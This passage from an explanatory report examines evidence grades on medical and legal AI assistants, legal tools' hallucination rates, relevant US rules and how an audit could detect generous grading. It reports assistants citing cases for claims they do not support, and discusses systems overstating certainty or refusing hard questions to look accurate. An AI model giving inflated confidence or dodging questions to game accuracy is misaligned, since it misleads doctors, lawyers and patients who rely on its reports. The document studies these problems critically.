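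The table compares the two approaches on a single answer. Suppose a doctor asks about oral cholera vaccines for an aid worker with a child, and an assistant makes four claims. The second column gives grades from the Cochrane review and the US advisory committee. The third gives grades assigned by hand using EvidenceGrade's published definitions, so the software might produce different ones.

| Claim | Published grade | Letter the definitions suggest |
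|---|---|---|
| Two doses of Shanchol reduce cholera cases over one year | High | A |
| Two doses of Shanchol reduce cases over two years | Moderate, because the two trials disagree | A or B |
| Euvichol-Plus protects about as well as Shanchol | None, because the review found no eligible trials | B, because the evidence is immune responses |
| A different oral vaccine is safe for children | Low, because few children took part | B or C |

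An assistant that only relays existing grades leaves the third claim ungraded. This matters because Shanchol's manufacturer decided to discontinue it, so the best-graded claim in the answer concerns a vaccine that the aid worker probably can't get. An assistant that generates grades can also rate the claim about the available vaccine, for which B seems reasonable.

The published grade works better for the fourth claim. EvidenceGrade's definitions list a modest sample as a typical reason for a B, so the weakness that led the committee to choose "low" could look much less serious. Giving the whole answer one letter would be worse, because an A would exaggerate the safety evidence in children and a C would understate the evidence for one-year protection.

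Published grades also go out of date. A generated grade can take a large new trial into account at once, while a review may not be updated for years. An assistant that passes on a published grade should therefore show its date and, ideally, any relevant trials published since. A generated grade needs a date too, because a model update could change it without any new study.

When a published grade is wrong, a reader can find the reviewers' names, read their reasons and ask for a correction. A reader can notice the doubtful Kolkata figures in the Cochrane review this way. The company that makes the assistant is responsible only for copying the grade accurately and attaching it to the right claim. If the assistant generates the grade itself, the company is responsible for the whole judgment, and a doctor can challenge it only if the software shows which papers it used and why it lowered the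 rating. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues explain that the GRADE Working Group's planned tool keeps a person in charge of that judgment, but nobody is in charge of it when an assistant generates a grade in the few seconds a doctor waits for an answer.

OpenEvidence has a partnership with Cochrane and promises to keep showing Cochrane reviews where they exist. Some doctors may therefore see Cochrane's "low" and EvidenceGrade's "B" for the same treatment. Hiding the disagreement would be a mistake, since the disagreement might reveal an outdated review or an error in the software.

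### Error rates in legal research products

Magesh and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of legal research assistants. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that they found hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries, depending on the product, though vendors had marketed some of these products as hallucination-free. Hallucinations here include both invented cases and real cases cited for claims they don't support. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites the same study for an error rate of about one query in six, which is the bottom of that range.

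The products have changed since then, and newer results look better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared three legal assistants (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct in substance and contained no errors. Alexi reports scoring 80% on accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four AI products scored within four points of each other, so the specialist tools had little advantage over a general chatbot.

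Even at 80%, one answer in five was missing or had something wrong with it. The test also left out the largest vendors. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public. This is publication bias, and a GRADE panel would be suspicious of the remaining results. Lawyers who use Westlaw's or LexisNexis' assistants seem to have no comparable recent figure.

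Users still report the subtler errors. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. An assistant might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defense on certain conditions when the case does not say that.

*Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't consistently fall with newer models. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that each release will be safer than the last.

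Software can check citations, but it raises many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of them (its recall) and had an F1 score of 55.0%. If both figures describe the same set of warnings, the share of its warnings that were right (its precision) follows from the formula for F1:

0.55 = 2 × precision × 0.844 / (precision + 0.844)

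precision ≈ 0.41

About six in ten warnings would then have been false. A lawyer could tolerate that before filing an important brief, but users of an assistant that flagged so many sound citations would soon start ignoring its warnings.

### What a graded legal answer could show

The main legal assistants link to the cases they cite, and those from Westlaw and LexisNexis can show the companies' citator flags beside those cases. A flag warns that a case may no longer be good law, but a case without one may still not support the sentence that cites it, so the Missouri answer could have passed every citator check. Neither company seems to publish a tested probability that an answer is right.

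*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a better test, which is whether the authority permits each important claim. That depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the case, the status of the source and whether the source supports the claim. The table uses invented details to show how an assistant might apply this test to the tenant who paid late for a year.

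| What could be uncertain | What the assistant would display |
|---|---|
| Whether the case exists and is still good law | "State supreme court, 2011. Found in the court's own records. One citator says a 2019 decision criticized it, and another says the decision distinguished it." |
| What the case holds | "Direct support, paragraph 14", with the passage itself. The other options would be "partial support", "passing remark" and "does not support". |
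| How a court would apply it | "Your lease says that accepting late rent waives nothing. No decision on such a clause found in this state. Courts in two other states disagree." |
| What the parties can prove | "This answer assumes that the landlord never objected in writing." |

None of the rows needs a percentage. A developer could add one to the second row after testing the assistant's support labels against lawyers' readings, but would need a record of similar disputes and their results to add one to the third. The phrase "no decision found" has the same three meanings as AskTrip's "limited evidence", so the assistant should also name the courts and years it searched.

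The display would take longer to read than "high confidence", and a tenant without a lawyer might not understand it. For that reader, the assistant could begin with one sentence, such as "The main rule favors you, but a clause in your lease may override it."

### What the rules require

No general US rule seems to require a medical or legal assistant to grade its evidence. Federal law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must also work with medical information, support recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them, so that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

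The Food and Drug Administration explains these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. A grade with its reasons and sources would help a doctor review a recommendation, but a letter grade alone would be one more thing to take on trust. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so a company can't use it for an assistant that advises patients.

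A 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, requires makers of certified health record systems to give users information about the decision support they supply. For predictive software, this information covers the training data, known risks and validation results. The rule applies to the record system's maker, so it doesn't cover a separate website a doctor opens in a browser. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirements for AI, so buyers may not be able to rely on federal rules to get this information.

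Lawyers have stricter duties, which fall on them rather than on the software. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that how much a lawyer must check an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts may not have to reread every contract it summarizes. Certainty grades that have been tested could therefore save lawyers some checking, but lawyers would still have to confirm that cited cases exist.

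States are adding their own rules. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output, and that the state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. The same paper cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October, a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Using a specialist product or relying on a confidence label would do little to excuse a failure to verify.

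### Incentives to grade generously

Courts punish the lawyer who files a bad citation, and a patient who receives the wrong dose usually blames the doctor first. Vendors therefore have less reason to be cautious than their users do. They also compete for those users, and participants in Kim's experiment were less willing to return to an AI that expressed doubt in the first person.

OpenEvidence has a further conflict of interest because it is free to doctors and earns money from advertising, although Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that an ad-free version for large hospitals was being developed. If drug companies buy the ads, they will prefer an A beside their products. There is no sign that advertising affects the letter grades, but users cannot rule it out.

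Companies also have some incentive to grade cautiously. A company whose A grades keep turning out to be wrong would lose doctors' trust, and Trip made its display more cautious within days of a complaint. But a doctor can notice a misleading green box at a glance and can't tell just by looking at a B that it should have been a C.

An audit could detect generous grading if it measured the direction of disagreements as well as their number. iatroX's *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* suggests comparing the letters with the ratings of several GRADE-trained reviewers, outcome by outcome. OpenEvidence would first have to say which GRADE level each letter corresponds to. Suppose the reviewers then grade 200 claims without seeing the letters and disagree with the software on 80. If the software has no bias toward high grades, it should be higher than the reviewers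 in about 40 of those cases, with a standard deviation of:

√(80 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.5

If it is higher in 56, the excess is more than three standard deviations, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 audits. Kappa would not show this excess because it counts grades that are too high and too low as equally wrong.

The auditors could run the same comparison separately for advertised and unadvertised drugs. They would also need to count the U grades, since a company could make its letter grades look accurate by refusing to grade the hard questions. iatroX recommends including difficult cases, such as a meta-analysis of weak studies or an answer whose claims vary widely in how well they are supported. Several papers on one group of patients would be another good test, because the grade should stay the same when the auditors add the duplicates.

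The auditors should also check whether an A grade discourages doctors from opening the sources. For all these tests, the company would have to give outside reviewers access, keep one version of the software unchanged during the audit and agree in advance to publish the results. Without that agreement, it could withdraw after seeing the results, as a legal vendor apparently did in the Vals test.
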